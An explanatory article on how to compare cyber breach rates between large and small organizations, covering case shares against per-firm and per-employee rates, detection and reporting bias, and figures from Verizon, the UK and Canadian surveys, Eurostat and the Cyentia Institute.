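# Breach rates and security maturity by organization size: how to read the evidence

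## What to define before comparing large and small organizations

Organizations of every size lose data to criminals, spies and their own mistakes. Researchers have been collecting cases for about two decades and often group the victims by size. Insurers, regulators and company boards use these groupings to estimate how likely a particular organization is to be attacked. They need a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to the new one to base an estimate on, and size is among the easiest attributes to look up. The question is whether larger organizations suffer more or fewer serious security compromises than smaller ones.

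One expectation is that larger organizations are better protected. A bank with 20,000 employees can afford dedicated staff to monitor its network overnight, which a dental practice cannot. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a yearly study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the smallest businesses as typically less mature in their security and attributes this to their scale and limited resources.

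The opposite expectation is that larger organizations are more exposed to attack. The same bank runs thousands of servers, buys from hundreds of suppliers and employs 20,000 people, any of whom might open a malicious attachment. These are all part of its attack surface, meaning the systems, accounts, suppliers and people through which an attacker could get in. The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm that analyses cyber losses, points to the many outside vendors that large organizations use. A breach that involves a supplier, a partner or software from outside the organization is called a third-party breach. Large organizations also tend to have more worth stealing.

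Both expectations can be true. A large organization can defend each system better than a smaller one does and still have attackers get in more often because it has so many more systems. So the answer depends on which effect is bigger, and it can also reverse if you count something different.

### Incidents, breaches and serious compromises

An incident is an event that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an organization's information, meaning that someone reads it without permission, alters it or makes it inaccessible. A breach is an incident in which someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorized party. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly analysis by the US telecoms company, uses both words this way. It gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, which is an incident but usually not a breach because it knocks a website offline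 with a flood of traffic without taking any data. A database left open on the internet counts as a breach only if someone confirms that an outsider got the data.

Other sources use broader definitions. The Cyentia Institute treats "security incident", "cyber event" and "loss event" as the same thing, and its categories include system failures not caused by an attacker, so a server room lost to a flood can count.

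DSIT asks about any "breach or attack", an even looser definition that includes phishing (fraudulent messages that try to trick the reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file). A firm that received one such email and deleted it counts the same as a firm that lost its customer database. DSIT therefore also publishes a narrower figure for cyber crime, which excludes attacks that software stopped and includes phishing only where an employee engaged with the message or the sender had specifically targeted the organization. Ransomware, which locks an organization's data so that criminals can charge for its return, counts as a crime in the survey only if somebody demanded a ransom.

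A serious compromise is a breach or intrusion that causes a large loss or the theft of an organization's most valuable data. This category matters most for the question but has no standard measure, so studies usually use financial loss instead. The Cyentia Institute has a separate study of the costliest 5% of incidents, and NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), a yearly compilation of insurance claims, separates out claims of $5 million or more.

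Dollar losses are a flawed measure for comparing large and small organizations. A large organization can cross a fixed dollar threshold much more easily. A $5 million loss is minor for a company with $10 billion in revenue but would put a company with $3 million in revenue out of business. Dollar losses also leave out almost all the harm from some thefts. The Cyentia Institute's loss figures mostly cover direct costs such as response work, lost revenue and lawsuits, so if a competitor quietly copies a design and profits from it five years later, the recorded loss may be close to zero.

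Security maturity is how far an organization has the staff, controls, monitoring and rehearsed procedures to prevent, notice and contain attacks. DSIT asks about many of these, including two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password), monitoring of users, a formal plan for responding to incidents, and a board member responsible for security. A "yes" shows that a measure exists, but not that it works or that anybody has practised the plan.

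Whether an organization was breached also doesn't show how mature its security is. Tony Martin-Vegue, a cyber risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, notes that its victims include weakly defended organizations that were easy targets, decently defended ones that had bad luck, and strong ones that met a determined attacker.

### What counts as large

Size can mean the number of employees, yearly revenue or the number of systems an organization runs. Verizon uses a single cutoff of 1,000 employees. DSIT uses cutoffs of 10, 50 and 250 employees to separate micro, small, medium and large businesses. The Cyentia Institute sorts organizations by revenue into six tiers, from under $10 million to over $100 billion. NetDiligence also uses revenue, with a single cutoff of $2 billion.

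A manufacturer with 400 employees is large by DSIT's definition and small by Verizon's. A company with $1.5 billion in revenue is among NetDiligence's small and medium-sized enterprises, although it might employ 5,000 people and would be in the fourth of Cyentia's six tiers. Revenue and headcount can also put the same company in very different size classes. A commodity trader may turn over billions with a few hundred staff, while a cleaning contractor needs thousands of people to earn a small fraction of that. A result about "small firms" in one source therefore may not apply to the "small firms" in another.

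The number of systems is probably the closest of these measures to the attack surface. A software company of 50 people may run more servers than a restaurant chain of 2,000. None of the four sources sorts organizations this way, presumably because outsiders cannot count most of an organization's systems and many organizations have no complete list themselves.

A comparison also needs to define where one organization ends and the next begins. DSIT samples whole enterprises instead of individual offices, reasoning that a company with many sites usually handles security centrally. But it accepts franchisees that share a company name as separate respondents, so a burger chain might count as one large organization or several hundred small ones. The Cyentia Institute suspects the opposite distortion, with incidents at subsidiaries recorded under the holding company's name.

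### Three ways of counting

A hypothetical economy has ten large firms with 5,000 employees each and a thousand small firms with 20 employees each. In one year, four of the large firms and 96 of the small ones have exactly one breach each.

| | Ten large firms | Thousand small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in total | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Firms with a breach | 4 | 96 |
| Case share | 4% | 96% |
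| Breach rate | 40% | 9.6% |
| Breaches per 1,000 employees | 0.08 | 4.8 |

The case share is the fraction of recorded victims that fall in a size group. Small firms have a large case share, mostly because nearly all firms are small. The case share is the right measure for deciding which kind of victim a police helpline should prepare for, but it does not give any firm's probability of having a breach.

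The breach rate is the fraction of all organizations in a size group that have at least one breach or incident in a year. The large firms look about four times worse by this measure. It is the useful measure for a firm that wants to estimate its own chances.

The per-employee rate divides a group's breaches by its number of employees, and the small firms again do worse, by a factor of 60. This rate is relevant to whether large organizations defend themselves well for their size. Suppose that each employee of a small firm independently had a 0.5% chance per year of letting an attacker in. A firm with 20 employees would then have a breach rate of 1 − (1 − 0.005)^20, or about 9.5%, which is close to the invented 9.6%. At the same risk per person, a firm with 5,000 employees would be practically certain to have a breach every year. The large firms' 40% is therefore much lower than their headcount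 would predict at equal risk per person, even though it is higher than the small firms' rate.

The calculation is crude because employees' mistakes are not independent and many attacks go through a server without involving an employee. Still, it shows how a large organization could have more breaches than a small one but less risk per person.

The breach rate is the share of firms with at least one breach, so repeat breaches at the same firm don't change it. If each of the four large firms had three breaches instead of one, there would be 12 breaches among ten firms, or 1.2 per firm, but the breach rate would still be 40%. The Cyentia Institute publishes both a ratio of incidents to firms and a yearly probability of at least one incident, and the two are not interchangeable.

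A breach rate also depends on its denominator, the number of organizations by which the count of victims is divided. Nobody knows how many organizations exist in the world, so the Cyentia Institute calculates yearly probabilities using only the organizations that already appear in its incident database, and treats the result as a cautious upper estimate. In the invented economy, suppose that all ten large firms had appeared in such a database at some time but only 300 of the small ones had. The small firms' rate would rise from 9.6% to 32% while the large firms' stayed at 40%, so most of the gap would disappear even though the breaches were the same.

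### From attempted attacks to recorded breaches

Even a good denominator leaves the numerator to worry about, because a breach has to pass through several stages before a researcher can count it:

*observed rate = attacks attempted × share that succeed × share detected × share reported*

The first term is the number of attempts per organization per year, and the others are fractions between zero and one. The product of all the terms is the number of recorded breaches per organization per year. When that number is small, it nearly equals the breach rate. When it is larger, it exceeds the breach rate because some organizations are breached more than once. For example, if breaches occur at random, an average of two per organization means that about 86% of organizations have at least one.

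Martin-Vegue describes much the same chain for Verizon's cases. The attack had to succeed, someone had to notice it, the record had to meet Verizon's quality criteria, and one of Verizon's contributors had to have access to it. (The last two conditions both fall under "reported" in the formula.)

Larger organizations should face more attempted attacks. They have more email addresses to write to and more machines to scan, and they can pay a bigger ransom. Fame may matter less than expected, since Verizon describes many ransomware groups as opportunists who attack any organization with a stolen password or an unpatched device. But larger organizations have more accounts and devices, so they also give opportunists more of these openings.

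A smaller share of attempts should succeed against larger organizations, provided that their spending on security maturity buys real protection. This is the least certain of the four, because large organizations have more servers to keep track of, and a single forgotten one can let an attacker in despite careful work elsewhere.

The share of breaches detected should rise with size, since monitoring costs money and larger organizations can afford more of it. The share reported should also rise, because large organizations face more disclosure rules and more press attention. Some factors work against reporting, however. DSIT warns that organizations with substantial incidents may be less willing to take part in a survey, and a well-known company has a lot of reputation to protect.

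How often an organization is breached depends only on how many attempts it faces and how many of them succeed. Detection bias arises when some organizations notice a larger share of their breaches than others do, and disclosure bias arises when a larger share of some organizations' detected breaches becomes public. Together they can reverse a comparison. For example, a large firm that faces 40 serious attempts a year, of which 0.5% succeed, has 0.2 breaches a year. A small firm that faces 10, of which 2.5% succeed, has 0.25. If the large firm detects 90% of its breaches and reports 80% of those, while the small firm detects 50% and reports 20% of those, the observed rates are 0.144 and 0.025 a year. The large firm then appears to have nearly six times as many breaches as the small one, although it actually has fewer.

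These shares will also differ by type of attack. Ransomware victims learn of the attack because the criminals demand payment, but an intruder who copies files and leaves may never appear in anyone's figures.

### Where the numbers come from

The available sources draw on different points in this chain, and only some include organizations that had no breach. Random-sample surveys include them, so they can estimate a breach rate directly. For DSIT, the pollster Ipsos questioned 2,112 UK businesses chosen at random within bands of size, sector and region, then weighted the answers to match the business population. Respondents can only report breaches they noticed and are willing to admit. Outside security ratings also include organizations without breaches. A rating company scans the systems that an organization exposes to the internet and grades what it finds, such as outdated software. The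 grade measures visible upkeep and provides little information about what happens inside the network.

The remaining kinds of source start from victims. Pooled case files, such as Verizon's, combine anonymized records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic investigators, police forces and insurers, and translate them into one coding scheme. Public-record databases collect breach notices, company filings and court documents; the Cyentia Institute works from one with more than 150,000 incidents. Insurance claims supply the costs in NetDiligence's study and in Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), which uses the sums insurers have paid out or set aside. Claims leave out everyone without a policy. Finally, some researchers study breached firms in detail, as the Ponemon Institute does in a yearly report sponsored by IBM (2026). The latest edition covers 602 organizations,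 all of which had a breach, so it can show what a breach costs but not how likely one is.

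## Reading case counts: the Verizon breach report

Verizon's 2026 breach report covers 31,861 incidents, of which 22,625 were breaches, and sorts them by whether the victim had more than 1,000 employees. Among victims of known size, small organizations outnumber large ones by about 15 to one. Small organizations may be in more danger, but the count alone can't show it. Dividing the same count by the number of firms in each size group gives large organizations the higher rate.

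### How a case enters the file

Contributors to Verizon's report include the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and companies that negotiate with ransomware gangs. The report's common coding scheme, VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing), records who acted, what they did, which asset they affected, and whether it lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a hospital clerk posts a patient's file to the wrong address, the record would list an internal actor, an error of the type "misdelivery", a paper document and a loss of confidentiality.

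Verizon enters its own investigations directly, and some partners do the same with theirs. Verizon converts the other partners' existing records. The records are anonymous, which is probably one reason so many of them lack an organization size.

Verizon normally counts an incident only if it has at least seven details across 34 fields and at least one known category of action, such as hacking or error. Denial-of-service attacks are exempt from the seven-detail rule, and Verizon makes exceptions for confirmed breaches, so it can count a breach with very little information. The incident must also fall between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025 and must have harmed an organization, so a ransomware attack on someone's home laptop doesn't count.

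Verizon gives a maximum margin of error of plus or minus 0.9 percentage points for its breach figures. That margin covers only random sampling variation, not bias from how the cases reached Verizon, which describes its data as a sample of convenience. Publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to be included than classified ones. Verizon also warns that very common types of attack, ransomware in particular, may be overrepresented because examples are so easy to obtain.

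### The split by size

| | Up to 1,000 employees | More than 1,000 | Size unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 7,257 | 528 | 24,076 | 31,861 |
| Breaches | 7,153 | 466 | 15,006 | 22,625 |

Among breaches where the organization's size is known, 94% hit small organizations. Breaches known to involve small organizations are only 32% of all breaches, because two-thirds of the records give no size. Verizon treats "unknown" as unmeasured and leaves those records out of its percentages, which is reasonable if the missing sizes would split like the known ones. The share of incidents confirmed as breaches suggests that they wouldn't. It is nearly 99% for small organizations, 88% for large ones and 62% where the size is unknown. The records with a size therefore seem to come from a different mix of sources than those without, or at least to describe a different mix of events.

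The column for large organizations also contains few breaches per industry. Verizon's rule is to give no percentages for samples of fewer than 30, and only five of its 20 industries have at least 30 breaches at large organizations: information, professional services, finance, manufacturing and retail. Real estate has one, and agriculture has none.

The table also groups companies of 1,500 people with companies of 150,000. Most large firms are nearer the bottom of that range. According to firm counts in *Business process innovating companies, by company size*, a table from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, about three-quarters of US companies with 1,000 or more employees have fewer than 5,000.

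### Why 96% is not a probability

In its section on small and medium-sized businesses, Verizon reports that about 96% of ransomware victims of known size had fewer than 1,000 employees. Readers could easily mistake this for a 96% chance that a small business will suffer a ransomware attack, or for evidence that criminals prefer small businesses.

The 96% figure is the share of ransomware victims that are small, among those whose size Verizon knows. A business owner wants to know the chance that a small business becomes a victim, which also depends on how many small businesses there are. In the United States, about 99.8% of companies with employees have fewer than 1,000 of them, according to the NCSES count. If ransomware gangs chose among these companies at random, about 99.8% of the victims would be small. A share of 96% would then mean that small companies are victims less often than they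 would be under random selection.

Martin-Vegue's appendix to Verizon's report makes a similar point about the finding that 48% of breaches involved ransomware. The figure describes only organizations whose breaches passed the filters described earlier. It leaves out failed attacks and every organization that had no breach, so it does not mean that an organization has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack.

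Martin-Vegue suggests using the figures as a baseline for what a breach would look like, then adjusting up or down with local evidence. The strongest evidence is the organization's own history, along with what hired testers find when they try to break in, which controls it lacks, and how well it can detect an intrusion. In the appendix's example, a hospital reads that phishing often leads to stolen passwords in healthcare breaches. Phishing attacks have succeeded against it twice in 18 months, 28% of its staff click on simulated phishing messages, and its remote-access system has no two-factor authentication. The hospital concludes that it is more vulnerable than the baseline and moves phishing to the top of its list. Six months after it adds two-factor authentication and trains staff more often, the click rate has fallen to 8%.

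This is a sensible way to decide which attack to prepare for, but the hospital can't use it to estimate how likely a breach is.

### From case counts to rates

Converting the counts into a comparison of rates takes one division. If B is the number of breaches and F the number of firms, then

*(B large ÷ F large) ÷ (B small ÷ F small) = (B large ÷ B small) ÷ (F large ÷ F small)*

The left side is what we want to find, breaches per large firm divided by breaches per small firm. To calculate it, we need only the two ratios on the right side. The ratio of cases is 466 ÷ 7,153, or 0.065. For the ratio of firms, NCSES counts 5,033,879 US companies in 2023, of which 7,818 had at least 1,000 employees.

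Dividing by the number of employees instead of the number of firms gives breaches per employee. Firms with 1,000 or more employees had 62.4 million of the 122.7 million private-sector employees in 2020, according to *Number of private-sector employees by firm size and selected characteristics*, a table from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

| | Small | Large | Large ÷ small |
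|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of known size, worldwide | 7,153 | 466 | 0.065 |
| US firms, 2023 | 5,026,061 | 7,818 | 0.0016 |
| US private-sector employees, 2020 | 60.3 million | 62.4 million | 1.04 |
| **Breaches per firm** | | | **42** |
| **Breaches per employee** | | | **0.063** |

Whether small or large organizations have more breaches depends on the measure. Small organizations account for 15 times as many cases as large ones. Per firm, large organizations have about 42 times as many breaches as small ones, but per employee they have about one-sixteenth as many. The per-employee rate is lower because the average large firm in these figures has more than 600 times as many employees as the average small one (roughly 8,000 compared with 12).

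(Strictly, 42 compares breaches per firm. If large firms appear in the file more than once, the gap in breach rates is smaller.)

The ratio depends a good deal on what counts as a firm. The Census Bureau (2026) counted 5.58 million US firms with 1 to 499 employees in 2023, about 11% more than NCSES has in the same range. Using the larger count raises the ratio from 42 to about 47. The Census Bureau also counts 30.4 million businesses with no paid employees, mostly people working for themselves. Adding those to the small firms raises the ratio to about 300. It isn't clear that they belong there, since Verizon's small group starts at one employee, but a self-employed accountant can also lose clients' data.

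The employee figures vary less. Using AHRQ's pre-pandemic numbers from 2019, large firms have about one-thirteenth as many breaches per employee as small firms. *Percent of Universe and Sample per Stratum*, a sampling plan for the 2025–2027 rounds of the same survey, implies that about 49% of employment is at firms with 798 or more employees. That share would make the figure about one-fifteenth.

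One might also suspect that the result comes from the mix of industries. Perhaps large firms cluster in industries that criminals leave alone. The AHRQ table gives employees by industry, so it's possible to repeat the per-employee calculation within a few of them:

- In construction, large firms have about one-fourteenth as many breaches per employee as small ones.
- In utilities and transportation, the figure is about one-eighteenth.
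- In mining and manufacturing, it is about one-twenty-fourth.

These figures are based on only 8, 28 and 52 breaches at large organizations, so the differences between the industries probably mean little. But all three are in the same direction as the total, so the mix of industries is unlikely to explain the overall result.

These calculations divide worldwide breach counts by US firm counts, so they are only an illustration. Verizon's breaches come from 145 countries, and it places only 8,426 of them in Northern America. Dividing 466 breaches by 7,818 US firms would give a meaningless "breach rate" of 6% for large firms. The ratios are somewhat more reliable, because they assume only that the mix of large and small firms is similar elsewhere. The per-firm difference would disappear if the world had one large firm for every 15 small ones. The United States has one for every 643, and it's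 hard to imagine an economy with a ratio anywhere near one to 15.

The case file also includes government bodies and public schools, which the employee table leaves out. Removing public administration and education from the breaches lowers the ratio of cases only slightly, from 0.065 to 0.063.

### Where the unknown cases could fall

The 15,006 breaches of unknown size are a bigger problem than the choice of population. They outnumber the breaches at known large organizations by 32 to one. The ratio of large-organization to small-organization breaches would be 0.02 (466 ÷ 22,159) if they all happened at small organizations and 2.16 (15,472 ÷ 7,153) if they all happened at large ones.

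| If the unknown cases were | Ratio of cases | Ratio per firm | Ratio per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| All small | 0.02 | 14 | 0.02 |
| Split like the known cases | 0.065 | 42 | 0.063 |
| All large | 2.16 | 1,390 | 2.1 |

Neither extreme is realistic, but they show which conclusions depend on the missing sizes. Large firms have more recorded breaches per firm than small ones in both cases. Even if every victim of unknown size were small, the ratio would be 14 to 1. If breaches struck US firms at random, only about 35 of the 22,625 would be at large firms, but Verizon has already identified 466.

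The per-employee result would reverse only if about 74% of the unknown cases were at large organizations, compared with 6% of the known ones. That seems unlikely, though perhaps not absurd, because public administration accounts for 2,245 of the unknown cases and many government departments are large.

These bounds account for breaches where the organization's size is missing, but not for breaches that never reached Verizon. If a breach at a small firm were 42 times less likely to enter the file than a breach at a large one, the per-firm gap would disappear. That is a large difference, but a small firm may never notice an intruder, and it may have no insurer, forensic investigator or regulator to pass the case on.

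### What kind of breach has a known size

The known cases also seem to be mostly one kind of breach. Verizon attributes 100% of the small organizations' breaches to external attackers and 100% to a financial motive, after rounding. In the whole dataset, insiders appear in 12% of breaches and espionage in 13%. At the same rate, insiders would appear in more than 850 of the small organizations' 7,153 breaches, but the rounded figure allows for at most about 35.

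Verizon's summary for small organizations attributes almost no breaches to insiders, which isn't believable. Verizon classifies more than 1,700 breaches as Miscellaneous Errors, which are mistakes such as emailing data to the wrong person, and dental practices and local charities surely make such mistakes too. The summary probably omits them because the records of these mistakes seldom include the organization's size.

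Ransomware is the most likely explanation for the rest. The file has between 9,000 and 11,000 ransomware breaches, depending on whether the 48% applies to all breaches or only to those whose method Verizon could classify. Either number is more than enough to fill both columns of known size. The stolen data is also consistent with ransomware. Small organizations lost "internal" data in 97% of cases, and Verizon explains that this label is common in ransomware cases where nobody is sure what the criminals took.

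The industry figures loosely support this. The table compares the share of breaches with a known organization size to the attackers and motives Verizon reports for each industry.

| Industry | Size known | External attacker | Financial motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Construction | 64% | 99% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 45% | 95% | 87% |
| Education | 19% | 78% | 78% |
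| Utilities | 11% | 97% | 36% |

In industries where Verizon usually knows the victim's size, nearly all the attackers are outsiders after money. In utilities, where Verizon rarely knows it, 71% of breaches with a known motive involved espionage. Finance is one exception to this pattern, because the motive was financial in 98% of breaches although Verizon knows the victim's size in only 31%.

So the known breaches at small organizations are probably mostly ransomware, although other crimes for profit, such as tricking a company into paying a false invoice, would look the same in these percentages. The breaches at large organizations must be more mixed. Even if all 7,153 small breaches were ransomware, and they made up 96% of the ransomware victims of known size, only about 300 of the victims would be large. Roughly a third of the 466 large breaches would then be something else, or a little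 over a quarter if the 96% was rounded up from 95.5%.

The ratio of 0.065 compares ransomware at small organizations with a broader set of breaches at large ones. Ransomware alone gives a ratio of 4 to 96, or 0.042. With the same US counts of firms and employees, large firms still have more ransomware cases per firm (about 27 times as many) and fewer per employee (one twenty-fifth as many). The per-firm gap is a third smaller than with the 0.065 ratio.

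Ransomware gangs may also be why these records include the victim's size at all. They publish victims' names to pressure them, and anyone with a company's name can look up its headcount. Verizon now collects data on ransomware gangs in bulk, but it doubts their victim lists because some gangs repost old breaches or invent new ones to look more successful. When Verizon compared the lists with payments to known criminal accounts, the typical gang had received a payment from only about 9% of its published victims. In a separate set of cases, 31% of victims paid. Verizon thinks invented victims could explain part of the gap, along with victims who pay so quickly that their names never appear. It isn't clear whether the false entries would inflate the count for small organizations or large ones.

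### Comparing editions

A change in the shares of small and large organizations from one edition to the next would be weak evidence of a change in who gets breached. Verizon's contributors change over time, and the 2026 edition has more breaches than any before it, partly because of new contributors and the bulk collection of cases from extortion and espionage campaigns. If those campaigns mostly involve small companies, small companies' share of cases will rise even if every company's risk stays the same.

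New contributors can change the report's ransom figures considerably. After several companies that handle or trace ransom payments joined, Verizon's sample of payments tripled or quadrupled, depending on the year. The median payments for 2023 and 2024 no longer matched those in the previous edition, though the trend was still downward. The share of lost and stolen device incidents that counted as breaches changed even more abruptly, falling from 82% in the 2025 edition to 17% in 2026, perhaps because many victims couldn't confirm whether anyone had read the data.

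The small-business section has changed in a similar way. Personal data, such as customers' names and addresses, dropped off its list of commonly stolen data in 2026. A larger share of the small-business cases may now be ransomware attacks in which nobody recorded exactly what the criminals took. That is more likely than small businesses having stopped losing customer records within a year.

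## Turning counts into yearly rates per organization

The estimate that large firms have about 42 times as many breaches per firm as small ones came from dividing Verizon's cases by US firm counts. Random-sample surveys measure the rate directly and find much smaller gaps. On the main measures in the UK and Canadian surveys, large firms are 1.5 to 3 times as likely as small ones to report an incident in a given year.

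The Cyentia Institute also calculates rates from its database of public incidents, and its results are much further apart. By one measure, companies with over $100 billion in revenue are about 6 times as likely to have an incident in a year as companies with under $10 million. By another, they have about 1,170 times as many incidents per company. Large organizations have the higher rate in all of these sources, but the size of the difference varies enormously, mostly because the sources count different events and divide by different populations.

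### The UK survey

DSIT carried out its latest survey between August and December 2025 and asked about the previous 12 months.

| Employees | Any breach or attack | Any cyber crime | Firms in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 (micro) | 42% | 17% | 1,154 |
| 10–49 (small) | 46% | 24% | 507 |
| 50–249 (medium) | 65% | 41% | 296 |
| 250 or more (large) | 69% | 48% | 155 |

Large firms were 1.6 times as likely as micro firms to report a breach or attack and 2.8 times as likely to report a cyber crime.

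The sample of large firms is small. For figures near 70%, DSIT gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for large firms and about 6 for medium firms. The differences between 65% and 69% and between 42% and 46% could easily be due to chance. The rate of breaches and attacks clearly jumps at around 50 employees, but it isn't clear whether it keeps rising after that.

Charities show a similar pattern, which is a useful check because DSIT samples them separately and sorts them by income. Among charities with an income under £100,000, 22% reported a breach or attack, compared with 57% of those with £500,000 or more. The figures for cyber crime were 10% and 34%.

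The survey excludes sole traders and businesses with no IT or online presence. These are mostly tiny and have little for an attacker to reach, so including them would probably widen the gap between small and large firms. But part of that gap may be due to industry, if large firms are more common in the industries that report more attacks. In information and communication, 63% of businesses reported a breach or attack, compared with 31% in retail and wholesale, a bigger difference than the one between micro and large firms.

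A ratio of percentages also has an upper limit. When 42% of micro firms report a breach or attack, large firms can't be more than 2.4 times as likely to report one, even if they all do. One way to avoid this limit is to estimate the average number of attacks per firm. If attacks struck at random, a breach rate *p* would imply an average of −ln(1 − *p*) attacks per firm. That gives 0.54 for micro firms and 1.17 for large ones, a ratio of a little over 2. For cyber crime, the same conversion raises the ratio from 2.8 to 3.5.

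Attacks aren't spread randomly across businesses. If they were, a cyber crime rate of 19% across all businesses would mean about 0.2 crimes per business, but DSIT estimates 5.19 million crimes, which is between three and four per business. A few victims account for most of them. The median victim had three cyber crimes in the year, while the mean was 19, and 5% of victims had at least 100. The breach rate is therefore a poor guide to how many attacks a firm has to deal with.

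### How much of the UK gap is phishing

Phishing makes up about 99% of the estimated cyber crimes, and 93% of the businesses that had any cyber crime had at least one that involved phishing. Phishing is less dominant in the broader category of breaches and attacks, but 51% of affected businesses had phishing and nothing else.

DSIT compares large businesses with all businesses for each type of breach or attack. Most UK businesses are micro, so the figure for all businesses is a fair stand-in for small ones.

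| Type of breach or attack | All businesses | Large businesses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 38% | 63% | 1.7 |
| Impersonation of the organization or its staff | 12% | 47% | 3.9 |
| Viruses, spyware and similar malware | 7% | 23% | 3.3 |
| Denial of service | 3% | 9% | 3 |
| Ransomware | 1% | 7% | 7 |
| Unauthorized access by staff | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Unauthorized access by outsiders | 1% | 3% | 3 |

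Phishing has the smallest gap in the table. Almost any business with an email address receives fraudulent messages, so a large firm can't be much more likely to get at least one. The other types are rarer and have larger gaps, although the last three ratios are very imprecise. A published 1% could be 0.5% to 1.5% before rounding, so the ransomware ratio could be as low as 4 or as high as 15. Also, 7% of the large firms in the sample is only about 11 companies. These figures include failed attacks, so a firm whose software blocked a ransomware file would count.

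The cyber crime questions filter out most failed attacks. Excluding phishing as well gives the survey's closest measure of the rate of real compromises. By that measure, 3% of all businesses were victims, along with 4% of medium businesses and 6% of large ones. That would make large firms about twice as likely to be victims as businesses in general, though the difference was much bigger in the previous two years.

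| Survey | All businesses | Large businesses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/2024 | 3% | 16% | 5 |
| 2024/2025 | 4% | 15% | 4 |
| 2025/2026 | 3% | 6% | 2 |

The latest 6% represents about nine firms, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%. The fall from 15% is probably too large to be pure chance, but part of it may be luck in which firms the pollster reached. DSIT describes the year as having a record number of high-profile incidents, so it would be odd if large companies' risk had dropped by more than half. Averaging the three years gives about 12% for large businesses and 3% for all businesses, a ratio of nearly 4. These averages seem safer estimates than the latest year alone.

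Another way to filter out trivial cases is to count only breaches or attacks with a material outcome, such as stolen money or lost access to files. About 19% of affected businesses had one, and DSIT found no difference by size this year. If that share is the same for every size, about 8% of micro firms and 13% of large firms had a breach or attack with a material outcome, and the ratio stays at 1.6. The only outcome that differed by size was the loss or theft of assets, trade secrets or intellectual property, which happened to 3% of affected large firms and fewer than 0.5% of affected businesses overall. This is the outcome closest to a serious compromise, but 3% of affected large firms is only about three of the companies surveyed.

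The survey also allows a rough test of the per-employee rate. A cyber crime rate of 17% in a firm of nine people, the most a micro firm can have, corresponds to a chance of about 2% per person per year. At that rate, a firm of 250 people would have a 99% chance of at least one cyber crime, but the actual figure for firms with 250 or more people is 48%. Phishing crimes depend on what individual employees do, so headcount should matter a lot, yet the rate for large firms is far lower than their headcount would predict. Large firms may be better at preventing these crimes, but there are at least two other explanations. Criminals may write to only a few addresses at each firm, regardless of its size, and the person who answers the survey for a large firm may not know about every employee who opened a bad attachment.

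### Canada and the European Union

Statistics Canada's *Impact of cybercrime on Canadian businesses, 2023* (2024) describes a survey with a stricter reporting threshold. It asks businesses to report only the incidents that affected them, so a phishing email that somebody deleted shouldn't count. It covers enterprises outside public administration with at least 10 employees. Of the 12,462 enterprises sampled, 71% responded.

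In 2023, incidents affected 16% of these businesses and 30% of the large ones (250 or more employees). The survey's population had about 5,000 large, 30,000 medium-sized and 170,000 small businesses, which is enough to work out the rate for the smaller ones. Sixteen percent of 205,000 businesses is 32,800. About 1,500 of those were large, which leaves 31,300 of the 200,000 small and medium-sized businesses, or just under 16%. Large businesses were 1.9 times as likely to be affected.

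Global News (2022) reports that incidents in 2021 affected 16% of small, 25% of medium-sized and 37% of large businesses, so large firms were 2.3 times as likely to be affected as small ones. The gap seems to have narrowed, although the two years use slightly different comparison groups. The rate for large firms fell by 7 points, while the overall rate fell from 18% to 16%.

The Canadian filter explains most of the difference between Canada's 16% and the UK's 43%. In the UK, 30% of businesses with a breach or attack reported some impact, such as extra staff time or lost revenue, or about 13% of all businesses. The comparison isn't exact, because the UK figure includes businesses with fewer than 10 employees. Among UK businesses with a breach or attack, large ones seem to be affected more often. Of these large businesses, 35% had to introduce new protective measures, compared with 19% across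 all sizes. That is 24% of all large businesses and 8% of all businesses, a ratio of 3. Some of this gap may be because large firms have security staff whose job is to introduce new measures after an attack.

According to The Canadian Press' *Fewer break-ins, more con jobs* (2026), the 2025 results, released in October 2026, show that scams and fraud affected 55% of the businesses that had incidents, up from 50% in 2023. The share hit by ransomware fell from 13% to 8%. The 2023 ransomware figure implies that about 2% of all Canadian businesses with at least 10 employees had a ransomware attack that year. As in the UK, the survey mostly measures people being tricked, and attacks that shut companies down are a small part of the total.

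The EU's figures are less useful for this question because Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, counts hardware and software failures as incidents. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among EU countries least affected by ICT security incidents* (2025) reports that 21.5% of EU enterprises had an incident with consequences in 2023. The news site EU Reporter reports that 18.0% of enterprises had outages from hardware or software failures, so only 3.5% had some other kind of incident and no such outage. Large enterprises have more machines that can fail, so they could look worse on this measure even if nobody attacked them.

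The differences between EU countries also show why self-reported rates need caution. Finland's rate was 42.2% and Cyprus's was 12.9%. This is more likely because Finnish companies notice more of their incidents, or are more willing to report them, than because they are three times as bad at running computers. If differences in noticing and reporting can produce a threefold gap between countries, they could also produce much of the twofold gap between large and small firms.

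### Two ratios from one database

The Cyentia Institute's 2025 study makes two comparisons by revenue. The "relative probability" compares a firm's chance of having at least one incident in a year to the median for all organizations. The "multiple" compares the number of incidents in a revenue tier to the number of firms in it, using firm counts from the business data company Dun & Bradstreet.

| Yearly revenue | Relative probability | Compared with smallest | Multiple | Compared with smallest |
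|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 0.60 | 1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.67 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 4 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.80 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 14 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 1.20 | 2.0 | 32 | 60 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 2.49 | 4.2 | 77 | 145 |
| Over $100 billion | 3.46 | 5.8 | 620 | 1,170 |

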